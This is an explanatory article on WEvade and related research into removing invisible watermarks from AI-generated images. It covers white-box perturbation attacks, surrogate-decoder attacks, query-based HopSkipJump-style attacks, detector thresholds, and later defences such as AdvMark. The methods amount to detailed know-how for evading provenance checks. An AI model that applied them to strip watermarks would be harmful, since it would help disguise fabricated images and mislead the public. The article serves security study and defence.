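# WEvade: how small image changes defeat watermark-based detection of AI-generated images

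## How a watermark detector decides that an image is AI-generated

WEvade is a family of attacks on the invisible watermarks that companies hide in AI-generated images so that software can recognise them later. Zhengyuan Jiang, Jinghuai Zhang and Neil Zhenqiang Gong published it in 2023 at ACM CCS, a computer security conference. They found that an attacker can make the detector treat a watermarked image as an ordinary picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Their experiments cover only this kind of attack, called removal, and not forgery, in which an unmarked image passes as watermarked.

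Watermarks matter because the main alternative, passive detection, is weak. Passive detection looks for traces that an image generator leaves by accident. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) reported that the best passive method they knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about one ordinary image in a hundred. At that rate, a platform that receives a billion ordinary images a day would wrongly flag about ten million of them. Detecting a deliberate watermark can be far more accurate, at least when nobody is trying to remove it.

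### From encoder to verdict

When a provider's model generates an image from a user's prompt, the provider runs an encoder on the image before returning it. The encoder is a program that hides a string of n bits, called a watermark, in the pixels. The provider's own watermark is called the ground-truth watermark, w.

To check an image, the detector runs a decoder that extracts n bits from it. The decoder outputs n bits for any image, even one that never had a watermark. The detector then compares these bits with the watermark w, and the fraction that match is the bitwise accuracy. Gong's (2023) talk slides, *Evaluating the Robustness of Watermark-based Detection of AI-generated Content*, give a seven-bit example: 1010101 and 1010111 differ in one place, so the bitwise accuracy is 6/7, or about 0.86. An unaltered watermarked image scores close to 1, while an unwatermarked image scores about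 0.5 because about half the bits match by chance. The verdict depends on a detection threshold τ set between those two values.

Some schemes build the watermark into the image generator instead of adding it in a separate encoding step. Fernandez and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the open-source generator Stable Diffusion can switch off its watermark by commenting out one line of code. Their own scheme, Stable Signature, adjusts the last stage of the generator so that every image it produces contains the watermark w. Detection still uses a decoder and compares its output with w. WEvade does not use the encoder, so in principle it applies to these schemes as well.

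### The three schemes that WEvade attacked

An image change that no person would see can completely alter a neural network's output. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) started from this known weakness of neural networks and reasoned that faint changes could also carry a message to a network. WEvade later used the same weakness against the decoder. HiDDeN's encoder and decoder are both neural networks. The encoder copies the message across the whole image, so that it can embed any bit at any location. The decoder averages its readings over the image to produce one number per bit, which the program turns into a 0 or a 1. Training rewards keeping the marked image close to the original, decoding the hidden message correctly, and preventing a third network from telling marked images from unmarked ones. Jiang and colleagues used HiDDeN with 30-bit watermarks.

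UDH, short for universal deep hiding, also uses neural networks, but its encoder does not take the image being watermarked as input. In *UDH* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues used the method to hide one whole picture inside another. Their encoder turns the secret picture into a faint pattern, which is simply added to any cover image. They attributed the method's success to a difference in frequency, because the pattern consists of very fine detail while natural photographs are mostly smooth. Jiang and colleagues had the encoder draw a 256-bit watermark as a QR code and use that as the secret picture.

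The last scheme, an open-source library called invisible-watermark, uses an encoder and decoder that follow hand-designed rules instead of learned ones. Stable Diffusion used it to embed the text "StableDiffusionV1" in its images as a 136-bit watermark (17 characters of 8 bits each). Watermarks of this kind are fragile, and ordinary JPEG compression can erase Stable Diffusion's.

### Why learned watermarks looked robust

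Neural networks can learn to cope with compression. In standard training, the encoder's output goes straight to the decoder. Adversarial training puts an extra step between them. For each training image the program picks an edit at random, such as JPEG compression, added noise, blur or a change of brightness and contrast, and applies it before decoding. If E is the encoder, D the decoder, I an image and w_I a random watermark for that image, standard training minimises the total over all images of

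loss( D(E(I, w_I)), w_I )

and adversarial training minimises the total of

loss( D(E(I, w_I) + δ_I), w_I )

where δ_I is the change that the edit makes. Over many rounds the two networks settle on ways of writing the bits that survive the edits.

HiDDeN had a layer of this kind from the start, with crops, blur, JPEG compression and the random replacement of marked pixels by original ones. JPEG caused a technical problem, since its rounding step gives no gradient to learn from. Zhu and colleagues trained on two smooth approximations of it, and the resulting networks held up against real JPEG files. Their decoder could still recover the watermark with high accuracy from a crop that kept 3.5% of the image. (A reader who goes back to their paper should know that "adversarial training" there means the third network, the one that improves image quality, and not the edits.)

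By 2023, detection results looked even better. With 48-bit watermarks and a threshold that should flag one ordinary image in a billion by mistake, Stable Signature detected 99% of unedited generated images, 84% after a crop to a tenth of the picture, and 65% after a combination of cropping, colour change and compression. So researchers generally believed that learned watermarks were robust, and Gong names adversarial training as the reason.

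The evidence for that belief came mostly from edits that people make for other reasons, such as cropping or blurring, which damage the hidden bits by accident. An attacker can instead compute the change that damages them most, and Jiang and colleagues argued that earlier work had left this case unexplored. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that watermarks Google's AI-generated images, lists robustness to everyday changes and security against people trying to remove or fake the mark as separate requirements.

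### Two detectors and their false alarms

The standard design, the single-tail detector, flags an image when its bitwise accuracy is above τ. The detector misses watermarked images that have lost a few bits to compression if τ is very high, and flags photographs without a watermark if τ is too low. Jiang and colleagues choose τ to keep the false positive rate, the probability of flagging an unmarked image, below a set limit, usually 1 in 10,000.

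The calculation needs one design choice: the provider picks w at random, as if by n tosses of a fair coin. Take any unmarked photograph. The decoder reads some string out of it, and it does not matter which. Each bit of w agrees with that string with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The number of matching bits, m, therefore follows the binomial distribution B(n, 0.5), the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses. The false positive rate is the upper tail:

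FPR(single-tail) = Pr(m > nτ) = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over all whole k with nτ < k ≤ n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n bits match.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a double-tail detector, which flags an image when bitwise accuracy is above τ or below 1 − τ. It counters an attack that evades the single-tail detector by altering the image until every decoded bit flips. This turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a, so 0.97 becomes 0.03, which is far below τ, and the single-tail detector misses the image. The double-tail detector still catches it, because any accuracy above τ becomes one below 1 − τ. An unmarked image almost never scores as low as 0.03, just as it almost never scores as high as 0.97. The second tail is the same size as the first, so adding it doubles the false positive rate at any given τ.

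The 30-bit case is small enough to count. There are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible watermarks. Set τ = 25/30. Because the accuracy has to be strictly above τ, the single-tail detector needs at least 26 matches. For any given unmarked image, the number of watermarks that match in 26 or more places is

27,405 + 4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1 = 31,931

which gives a false positive rate of about 3.0 in 100,000. The double-tail detector also flags 4 matches or fewer, and its rate is about 5.9 in 100,000. Both are within the limit of 10 in 100,000.

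The 2023 paper rounds this threshold to 0.83, which is slightly less than 25/30, so a detector with τ set to exactly 0.83 would also flag images with 25 matches. That adds 142,506 watermarks to the count and raises even the single-tail rate to about 16 in 100,000, which is over the limit. In a related slip, the paper's printed formula starts its sum at nτ rounded up, so when nτ is a whole number, the sum includes a score that the strict inequality excludes.

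For 256 bits, the paper gives thresholds of about 0.613 for the single-tail detector and 0.621 for the double-tail one. The first is slightly too low, since the exact false positive rate at τ = 157/256 is 1.07 in 10,000. Both are much lower than the 0.83 for 30 bits because chance scores cluster more closely around 0.5 as the watermark gets longer. The standard deviation of the bitwise accuracy is 0.5/√n, which is about 0.09 for 30 bits and 0.03 for 256. A 30-bit detector therefore needs 87% of the bits to match before it can flag an image with confidence, while a 256-bit detector needs only about 62%.

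Without an attacker, both detectors had false positive and false negative rates close to zero on three collections of photographs, for any τ between 0.7 and 0.95 with HiDDeN and between 0.6 and 0.99 with UDH. The measured false positive rates followed the formula, though 100 test images per collection are too few to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The formula's randomness comes from the choice of w, but a provider draws w only once and then uses it for millions of images. The formula is exact as an average over all possible watermarks, but it may not hold for the one the provider drew. For example, if a decoder returned the same string for every unmarked photograph, a provider whose w was close to that string would flag all of them, and any other provider would flag none.

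Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits their HiDDeN decoder read from ordinary images were correlated and highly biased. They corrected this with whitening, a linear transformation that centres the decoder's outputs and removes the correlations between them. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same fault in the official decoders of two other schemes, TrustMark and VideoSeal, and in Stable Signature's when it runs without the correction. After whitening, the false alarm rates matched the theory on two sets of a million images each. A provider that wants to promise a false positive rate should measure it on real photographs, with the watermark w it actually uses. Stable Diffusion's watermark is readable text rather than a random string, so the double-tail threshold of 0.66 that Jiang and colleagues compute for its 136 bits is an approximation.

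### Where the decoder runs, and what an attacker can reach

An attacker who has the decoder is in the white-box setting. One who can only submit images to a detector and read the yes-or-no answers is in the black-box setting, and one who has neither the decoder nor access to a detector is in the no-box setting. The setting depends mostly on how the provider deploys its detector. How providers would do so was still an open question in 2023, and Jiang and colleagues sketched four possibilities.

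The provider may run detection as a service, keeping the decoder on its own servers and answering queries. This normally gives an attacker only black-box access, since getting the decoder itself would take an insider or a break-in. Google now runs a large service like this. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone site for checking whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools. The site opened to all users on 7 October and, according to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, also recognises watermarks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao services. The 2023 experiments did not include SynthID, the watermark that this site reads. A provider that runs detection as a service can limit how many queries it answers, and Gowal and colleagues mention limits on queries per second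 as one protection. But all the traffic then goes through one company, and Gowal and colleagues expect decoders eventually to check most of what people share on the web.

If the detector is an app or a browser plugin, the decoder is stored on the user's device. An attacker can query it, or take the program apart and extract the decoder, which turns black-box access into white-box access.

In public detection, the provider publishes both the decoder and the watermark w, so anyone can check an image. Stable Diffusion's decoder is public in this way. Every attacker then has white-box access and also knows w, whereas the white-box attacks in the 2023 paper assume that the attacker does not know w.

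Finally, the provider may share the decoder and w with selected third parties. The paper's example is OpenAI giving them to Twitter so that Twitter can detect OpenAI's images itself. A third party could leak them, as had recently happened when Meta shared its LLaMA language model with approved outsiders and one of them leaked it. Even without a leak, an attacker can get a slower form of black-box access by uploading an image and seeing whether the platform blocks it.

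The attacker's goal also differs between the settings. Members of the public and third parties can each choose their own τ, so Jiang and colleagues require a white-box attack to work against every threshold above 0.5 at once. A black-box attack has to beat only the detector it queries, but without knowing that detector's τ.

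## The attack when the decoder is available

An attacker who has the decoder can calculate how changing any pixel would affect each decoded bit. WEvade includes two attacks for this white-box setting. Both add a perturbation δ to a watermarked image I_w and aim to minimize the perturbation's size, ‖δ‖∞.

### Flipping every bit

The first attack, WEvade-W-I, adapts a well-known attack on image classifiers, which finds the smallest change that makes a network give the wrong label. A watermark decoder in effect gives n labels, one per bit, and WEvade-W-I looks for the smallest change that makes all of them flip:

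minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to D(I_w + δ) = ¬D(I_w)

Here D is the decoder and ¬ flips every bit of a string. The watermark w does not appear in the problem, so the attacker does not need to know it.

In Theorem 1, Jiang and colleagues prove what happens when the attack finds such a change. Suppose the detector flagged the original image because its bitwise accuracy a was above τ. The flip turns a into 1 − a. Because a is above τ, and τ is above 0.5,

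1 − a < 1 − τ < τ

So the single-tail detector always misses the attacked image, and the double-tail detector always flags it. Changing the threshold τ does not change either outcome, as long as the detector would have flagged the image before the attack. The experiments gave the same result, with an evasion rate of 100% against the single-tail detector and 0% against the double-tail detector.

### Aiming at a random watermark

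To evade both detectors, the attacker has to bring the bitwise accuracy close to 0.5, where unmarked images score. Writing BA(x, y) for the fraction of bits that match between two strings, and ε for a small tolerance, the ideal attack would be

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to |BA(D(I_w + δ), w) − 0.5| ≤ ε

The attacker cannot solve this directly because they do not know w, and because bitwise accuracy changes in jumps of 1/n, so it gives no gradient to follow.

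The attacker could replace w with D(I_w), the string that the decoder reads from the watermarked image before the attack. The two strings usually differ in only a few bits, but if the decoder misreads many bits, an accuracy of 0.5 against D(I_w) does not guarantee an accuracy near 0.5 against w.

The second attack, WEvade-W-II, avoids the problem by drawing a target watermark w_t at random, as if by n tosses of a fair coin. Whatever w is, each bit of w_t matches it with probability 0.5. If the attacker can make the decoder output w_t, about half the bits will match w, and the attacker never has to find out which ones. The problem becomes

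minimise loss( D(I_w + δ), w_t )

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r and BA(D(I_w + δ), w_t) ≥ 1 − ε

The first constraint limits the perturbation size to r. The second defines success as a decoded string that matches the target in all but a fraction ε of its bits. The loss measures how far the decoder's output is from the target, using the values before rounding to 0 or 1 because they change smoothly with the pixels. Jiang and colleagues tried four loss functions and found little difference between them.

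The attack solves this with one search inside another. The inner search keeps r fixed and uses gradient descent. Starting from no perturbation, it works out which small change to the pixels would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. If the perturbation grows beyond r, the search scales it back. It stops once the decoded string is close enough to the target. The outer search repeatedly halves a range of values to look for the smallest r at which the inner search succeeds. It tries smaller values if the inner search succeeds at the midpoint and larger ones if it fails.

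Gradient descent can miss a solution that exists, so the attack may not find the smallest possible perturbation. The perturbation sizes measured in the experiments are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs.

### How often it must succeed

Jiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the evasion rate of WEvade-W-II. Let d(x, y) be the number of bits in which two strings differ, and let w′ be the string decoded from the attacked image. When the attack meets its second constraint, w′ differs from the target in at most εn bits:

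d(w′, w_t) ≤ εn

The triangle inequality, applied to strings, means that the distance from w′ to w can differ from the distance from w_t to w by at most the distance between w′ and w_t. So

d(w_t, w) − εn ≤ d(w′, w) ≤ d(w_t, w) + εn

The double-tail detector misses the image when the number of differing bits is between (1 − τ)n and τn. That is certain to happen if the target's own distance from w lies in a slightly narrower range:

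(1 − τ + ε)n ≤ d(w_t, w) ≤ (τ − ε)n

The attacker drew w_t by coin tosses, so d(w_t, w) follows the binomial distribution B(n, 0.5), whatever w is. Let P(t) be the probability that such a count is at most t. The distribution is symmetric, so the chance of falling outside the range is twice the chance of exceeding its upper end. This gives Theorem 3:

evasion rate (double-tail) ≥ 2P(⌊(τ − ε)n⌋) − 1

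The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Theorem 2 covers the single-tail detector, which has only one tail to avoid, and its bound is P(⌊(τ − ε)n⌋). (The printed proof of Theorem 3 has the inequality in its first line the wrong way round, but the later steps use it correctly.)

The experiments used ε = 0.01, so εn is 0.3 for a 30-bit watermark. Two strings cannot differ by a fraction of a bit, so the decoder's output must match the target exactly. At τ = 0.6, (τ − ε)n is 17.7, which rounds down to 17. The probability of at most 17 heads in 30 tosses is 0.819, so the attack evades the double-tail detector at least 64% of the time.

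The true rate is higher. A detector with τ = 0.6 does not flag an image with exactly 18 matches, or one with exactly 12, but the rounding in the theorem leaves both cases out. Because the decoded string is exactly w_t, the true rate can be computed directly:

| Threshold τ | Evasion rate guaranteed by Theorem 3 | Exact evasion rate | Unmarked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% | 20% |
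| 0.7 | 96% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 25/30 | 99.97% | 99.994% | 0.006% |

The last two columns always add up to 100% because the exact evasion rate is one minus the double-tail false positive rate. Both rates depend on how many bits of the decoded string match the provider's w. That number has the same distribution whether w is random, as for an unmarked image, or w is fixed and the decoded string is random, as for an attacked image.

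This means that a provider cannot solve the problem by lowering τ. To catch one attacked image in five, it would also have to flag one innocent image in five. (For a particular w the two rates may differ somewhat, since real decoders read biased bits from ordinary photographs.)

A longer watermark does not help either. With 256 bits, Theorem 3 guarantees an evasion rate of about 99.7% at τ = 0.6, compared with 64% for 30 bits, because a long random target is more likely to match w in close to half its bits. A longer watermark lets the provider lower the threshold without exceeding its limit on false positives, but that limit also caps the share of attacked images the provider can catch.

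In the experiments, raising ε from 0.01 towards 0.2 reduced both the perturbation and the evasion rate. With 30 bits and τ = 0.7, the guaranteed evasion rate falls from 96% at ε = 0.01 to 80% at 0.1 and 14% at 0.2. The bits that miss the target are probably ones the attack has not yet flipped, so they tend to match w and raise the accuracy.

### How much the images had to change

The theorems assume that the attack finds a suitable perturbation, but they don't limit its size. A perturbation large enough to spoil the image would be of little use, so the experiments had to measure how large the perturbations were.

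Jiang and colleagues used images from three standard collections, COCO, ImageNet and Conceptual Captions. They took 10,000 images from each collection to train the encoder and decoder and another 100 from each to watermark and attack, and resized them all to 128 × 128 pixels. They tested HiDDeN with 30-bit watermarks and UDH with 256-bit ones.

The measured evasion rates were close to the bound in Theorem 3 on all three collections. They sometimes fell slightly below it, which is unsurprising because with 100 images and a true rate of 64%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

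Against HiDDeN on COCO, the average perturbation was below 0.02, the highest value on the published graph's scale. A perturbation of that size changes each pixel value by at most about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. WEvade-W-I needed larger changes than WEvade-W-II because it has to flip all 30 bits instead of about 15, but its perturbations were also very small.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also tested four ordinary edits: JPEG compression, random noise, blur, and changes of brightness and contrast. At each threshold τ, they adjusted the strength of each edit until its evasion rate was within one percentage point of WEvade-W-II's, then compared the perturbation sizes. This favoured the ordinary edits, because their strength could depend on τ, while WEvade-W-II had no access to it.

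The edits still needed much larger changes. On COCO with τ = 0.83, an evasion rate close to 100% required an average perturbation of 0.109 for noise, 0.211 for JPEG, 0.395 for blur, and 0.439 for brightness and contrast. When Jiang and colleagues kept the edits' perturbations no larger than WEvade-W-II's, the evasion rate was 0% for all four.

A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels contains 49,152 values. Random noise pushes some of them in a direction that helps flip a given bit and others in a direction that hinders it, so most of the effect cancels out. An attacker with access to the decoder can use its gradient to choose the direction of every change, so that tens of thousands of tiny changes add up.

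The size measure exaggerates the harm some edits do. Brightening a whole photograph by a tenth of the pixel range counts as a perturbation of 0.1, though the picture may still look fine. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two other measures: the ℓ2 norm, which combines the changes to all pixels, and SSIM, which scores how well an edited image keeps the local structure of the original. WEvade-W-II still changed the images much less than the ordinary edits did. The researchers acknowledge that all of these measures only approximate what a person would notice. In the 2023 talk, Gong called watermark-based detection "broken" in the white-box setting.

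### What adversarial training changed

The results above are for decoders with standard training. Jiang and colleagues also trained HiDDeN adversarially, with WEvade-W-II among the possible edits during training.

The evasion rate stayed the same, as the theorem predicts, because the proof does not depend on how the provider trained the decoder. But the attack needed a larger perturbation, and the scale of the published graph runs to 0.10 instead of 0.02. Jiang and colleagues judged that the attacked images still looked good, and they printed examples. At the top of that scale, a pixel value could change by about 25 out of 255, which might be visible in a smooth area such as a clear sky. The evidence that the changes remain invisible is therefore weaker than for standard training. The ordinary edits still needed much larger perturbations to reach the same evasion rates.

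Adversarial training also made the watermark harder to read in unattacked images. The average bitwise accuracy fell to about 0.87, or 26 of 30 bits. A detector with τ = 25/30 requires at least 26 matches, so it would probably miss many unattacked watermarked images. At τ = 0.95, the detector missed 99.6% of them.

Researchers have since tried to avoid this drawback. In *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained several schemes against ordinary edits, AI-based image regeneration and WEvade together. HiDDeN then read 88% of the bits correctly from unattacked COCO images, close to the 2023 figure, and 57% under a white-box WEvade attack with a limited perturbation size. MBRS, a newer scheme, read 93% and 82% respectively. Even 82% is fewer than 25 bits out of 30, so the average attacked image would escape a detector with τ = 25/30.

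Chen and colleagues' method, AdvMark, starts from MBRS and mainly retrains the encoder, changing the decoder only when the encoder alone is not enough. The retraining is meant to make it harder to change the string decoded from a watermarked image, without affecting how the decoder reads ordinary images. AdvMark correctly read essentially all the bits from unattacked images and 98% under WEvade. Without the encoder retraining, accuracy under WEvade fell to 50%.

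That is a large improvement, but the test differs from the 2023 experiments. WEvade-W-II as published keeps raising r until the attack succeeds, while this test fixed a limit and measured how many bits survived. It therefore doesn't show how much further an attacker would have to go, or whether the change would then be visible. None of the ten attacks in the study was designed to beat AdvMark. Adversarial training also gives no guarantee against attacks outside its training set, whereas randomized smoothing can be used to prove a limit on the effect of any small perturbation.

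### Larger images and later attacks

The 2023 white-box experiments used small images and only 100 test cases per collection, and the images came from general collections instead of an AI image generator. The source of the images probably matters little, because the attack uses only the image and the decoder. Image size could matter more, because a larger image gives the encoder more room to hide a robust watermark but also gives the attacker more pixels to change.

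A newer test suggests that image size alone does not protect a watermark. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) attacked two recent learned schemes, VideoSeal and TrustMark, on 200 watermarked photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels. They used a different white-box attack, which minimises the total squared change instead of the largest single change. Their detector also flags inverted watermarks, so flipping every bit would not have evaded it.

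The attack erased the watermarks at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of around 60 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing one pixel value in fifteen by a single step would give the same ratio. An image file with 8 bits per colour cannot store a change smaller than one step, so the attack's perturbation was close to the smallest that such a file can hold.

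Gesny and Giboulot ran the same test on Broken-Arrows, a hand-designed scheme from 2008. Even with the secret key, an attacker had to make a change roughly ten times as large, at about 40 decibels, to remove every watermark. They attribute the difference to blind spots in neural networks that the older scheme's construction rules out. The weakness may therefore belong more to learned decoders than to watermarking in general, although their study left out crops, rotations and other geometric edits, which modern schemes usually handle.

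*LiBRA* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attack mainly with WEvade-W-II, on 5,000 images generated with Stable Signature. A double-tail detector flagged 2% of WEvade-W-II's images and 3% of LiBRA's. LiBRA kept the images closer to the originals (an SSIM of 0.970 against 0.951, where 1 means identical) and took half the time, but it assumes the attacker knows the watermark w or can estimate it.

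A detector could also use more than the number of matching bits. Ye and colleagues tested one that also checks how widely the decoder's confidence varies from bit to bit, and it flagged 64% of LiBRA's images. After they changed the attack to account for this check, the figure fell to 9%, with only a slight loss of image quality.

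## The attack when the decoder is not available

If a provider keeps its decoder on its own servers, an attacker cannot compute the gradients that white-box attacks need. *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023) describes two approaches that do not require these gradients. The attacker can train another decoder and attack that one instead, or can send altered images to the real detector and learn from its yes-or-no outputs.

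### One surrogate decoder

In the first attack, WEvade-B-S, the attacker collects some images, trains an encoder and a surrogate decoder on them with the provider's watermarking method, and runs WEvade-W-II against the surrogate. The attacker hopes that an image that evades detection by the surrogate will also evade detection by the real decoder. Jiang and colleagues list WEvade-B-S as a black-box attack, but it makes no queries and does not use τ, so it also works in the no-box setting.

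In the experiments, the evasion rate fell to 0 as τ fell. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the two decoders reading different strings from the same image. This is to be expected, because training rewards an encoder and its own decoder for agreeing with each other, but doesn't make two separately trained pairs encode a given bit in the same way.

Different strings cannot be the whole explanation, though. If the real decoder decoded a random string from the attacked image, the bitwise accuracy would be about 0.5 and the image would evade detection. The detector flags the image because the real decoder still decodes most of w correctly. The perturbation exploits weaknesses of the surrogate, and probably affects the real decoder little more than faint noise would. This also fits the pattern in τ, since a few wrong bits can bring the bitwise accuracy below a high threshold but not a low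 one.

### Theorem 4 and its weak step

Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound for this attack. They call the surrogate decoder D′ and the real decoder D (β, γ)-similar if, for an image I drawn uniformly at random from the space of watermarked images,

Pr( BA(D′(I), D(I)) ≥ β ) ≥ γ

The decoders agree on at least a fraction β of the bits for at least a fraction γ of the images. For example, if β is 0.9 and γ is 0.8, they agree on at least 27 of 30 bits for at least 80% of the images.

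The proof extends the argument for WEvade-W-II. After the attack, D′ reads a string that differs from the random target w_t in at most εn bits. If the two decoders agree on a fraction β of the bits of this image, D's string differs from that of D′ in at most (1 − β)n bits. D's string is therefore within (1 − β + ε)n bits of the target. This larger allowance replaces εn in the earlier bounds, and the factor γ accounts for images on which the decoders disagree too much:

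evasion rate (single-tail) ≥ γP(⌊(τ + β − ε − 1)n⌋)

evasion rate (double-tail) ≥ 2γP(⌊(τ + β − ε − 1)n⌋) − 1

As before, P(t) is the probability of at most t heads in n tosses. When β and γ are both 1, the formulas reduce to Theorems 2 and 3.

The guarantee disappears quickly as the decoders diverge. With 30 bits, ε = 0.01 and τ = 25/30, the double-tail bound is 79% if the decoders agree on at least 27 bits for 90% of images. If they agree on only 20 bits, the bound is below zero even when γ is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The attack can still succeed when the bound is low, so the theorem cannot explain the zeros in the experiments.

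The proof also has a gap, because the definition of similarity concerns images drawn at random, but the proof applies it to an image that the attacker has chosen by optimisation. Suppose that both decoders correctly decode w from every image that the provider watermarks. They are then perfectly similar, and Theorem 4 implies the same evasion rate as a white-box attack. But the optimisation may find a change that makes D′ decode the image incorrectly and has no effect on D. D would still decode w, and the evasion rate would be 0. Widening the "space of watermarked images" to include every slightly altered version does not close the gap, because the few versions that the attack selects would hardly affect γ.

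The theorem would hold if the definition required the decoders to agree on the attacked images themselves. But nobody could check that condition without running the real decoder, which the attacker does not have. The bound could then describe an attack afterwards but not predict whether it will work. (The proof also multiplies two probabilities as though the events were independent. That matters less, because a bound without this assumption is only slightly weaker for the single-tail detector and no weaker for the double-tail one wherever the printed bound is above zero.)

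### Learning from yes-or-no answers

WEvade-B-Q, the second attack, queries the real detector. (One paragraph of the 2023 paper calls it WEvade-B-S by mistake.) It builds on HopSkipJump, a method for fooling classifiers that return only a label, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019). The attack starts from an altered image that already evades detection, usually one far too damaged to be useful, and moves it back towards the original while making sure it still evades detection.

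Each round has three steps. The attack first searches between the current image and the watermarked original for the boundary where the detector's answer changes. It then makes many tiny random changes to the image at that boundary and queries the detector about each one. Write φ = 1 if the changed image evades and φ = −1 if the detector flags it. For B random directions u_b and a small step η, the attack computes

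v = (1/B) Σ φ(x + ηu_b) u_b

This average adds the directions that lead to evasion and subtracts the others, so v points roughly towards the side of the boundary where images evade detection. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, for an image exactly on the boundary, the average direction of this estimate approaches that of the true gradient as η shrinks. The attacker can thus use many one-bit answers to approximate the gradient that the decoder would have supplied directly. In the third step, the attack moves the image along v, so the next boundary search usually ends closer to the original.

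The number of queries determines how practical such an attack is. On ImageNet photographs, HopSkipJump made a standard classifier give a wrong label with a median perturbation of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.007 after 20,000. An earlier method, Boundary Attack, needed 0.262 and 0.030 at the same query counts.

Jiang and colleagues found that HopSkipJump alone left large perturbations on watermarked images, so they made two changes to it. HopSkipJump normally starts from the watermarked image blended with random noise, which can be far from the image itself. WEvade-B-Q instead tries JPEG-compressed copies of the watermarked image, from mild to severe compression, and starts from the first one that evades detection. If none does, it uses the noisy start. It also stops early if the perturbation has grown for several rounds in a row, and returns the smallest perturbation it found.

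Both changes helped against UDH, where WEvade-B-Q needed much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump. Against HiDDeN, the two methods did about equally well. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a detector for 30-bit watermarks has a simpler boundary, so the choice of starting point would matter less.

### What a few queries can achieve

WEvade-B-Q always has an evasion rate of 1 because it keeps only images that the detector has already classified as not AI-generated. The useful measures are therefore the size of the perturbation and the number of queries to the detector.

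The guarantee also applies only to the detector that the attacker queried. WEvade-W-II aims for a bitwise accuracy near 0.5, whereas WEvade-B-Q stops close to the queried detector's boundary. An image with a bitwise accuracy of exactly 25/30 evades a queried detector with τ = 25/30, but a second detector with τ = 0.7 would flag it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on HiDDeN with standard training, using COCO images and τ = 0.83. With at most 30 queries per image, the average perturbation was 0.032, or about 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The ordinary edits in the white-box comparison needed perturbations between 0.109 and 0.439 to evade detection almost every time.

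The attack may have used more than 30 queries. The published procedure checks the budget only at the start of a round and does not count the queries that find the starting image. In the original HopSkipJump experiments, the first round alone used 100 queries to estimate a direction. Either WEvade-B-Q used much smaller rounds, or it used more queries than the smallest budgets indicate. Even a few hundred queries would be a small number for one image, so this affects the exact figure more than the conclusion.

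Larger query budgets reduced the average perturbation further, quickly at first. Lower thresholds increased it, because more bits have to change before the image evades detection. WEvade-B-Q therefore needed smaller changes than the white-box attack at τ = 0.9, where flipping a few bits is enough, and larger ones at τ = 0.6. The double-tail detector offered no extra protection, because the attack approaches the boundary from whichever side it started on and works without information about how the detector reaches its decision.

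When the decoder had been adversarially trained, an attacker needed more queries to shrink the perturbation to the same size, but Jiang and colleagues report that a moderate number was still enough. The result of 0.032 does not apply to these decoders.

The attacker has to query the detector anew for every image, whereas a surrogate decoder needs to be trained only once. The attack therefore suits someone with a single important picture better than someone who wants thousands of images to evade detection. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a fake photograph from 2023 that appeared to show Elon Musk on a date with Mary Barra, the head of General Motors. Public detectors such as Google's have since made this kind of query access realistic. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) expect such detectors to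 become the norm, but note that providers usually limit the rate of queries and that this kind of attack must wait for earlier answers before choosing its next queries.

Newer watermarks have also failed against attackers with yes-or-no access. Gesny and Giboulot tested a more recent attack on VideoSeal and TrustMark, allowing 2,000 queries per image. Removing every watermark from the hand-designed Broken-Arrows scheme required nearly 15 decibels more distortion, or a typical pixel change more than five times as large. The starting point seems to matter here too, because the first evading images found against Broken-Arrows were further from the originals than those found against VideoSeal, and a bad start slows all the later rounds.

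Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *VideoMarkBench* that an attacker with enough queries could also remove the video watermarks they tested.

### Stable Diffusion's own watermark

Jiang and colleagues trained the watermarks used in the HiDDeN and UDH experiments themselves. They also tested Stable Diffusion's built-in watermark on 100 images generated with its default settings. The decoder read all 136 bits correctly from every unaltered image.

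WEvade-B-Q evaded the double-tail detector at τ = 0.66 with much smaller changes than JPEG compression needed. But an attacker hardly needs it here, because JPEG at a quality of around 80 out of 100 already reduced the average bitwise accuracy to about 0.5. Websites often compress uploaded pictures that much, so this watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. The test is therefore better evidence that the old watermark was fragile than that the attack was strong.

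HiDDeN is also no longer a hard watermark to attack. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 removal methods against 32 watermarking schemes, and HiDDeN and the method behind Stable Diffusion's watermark were among the least robust. Several newer schemes were much more robust at the same visibility, but none withstood every method. The most damaging methods used another image generator to redraw the picture, which requires neither the decoder nor a detector. Watermarks built into the generation process survived redrawing better than those added afterwards.

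### Many surrogates instead of one

*A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same research group, showed that attackers can be effective against learned watermarks without a decoder or a detector. The failure of WEvade-B-S had suggested that such attackers could do little. The new attack, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, replaced the single surrogate with as many as 100.

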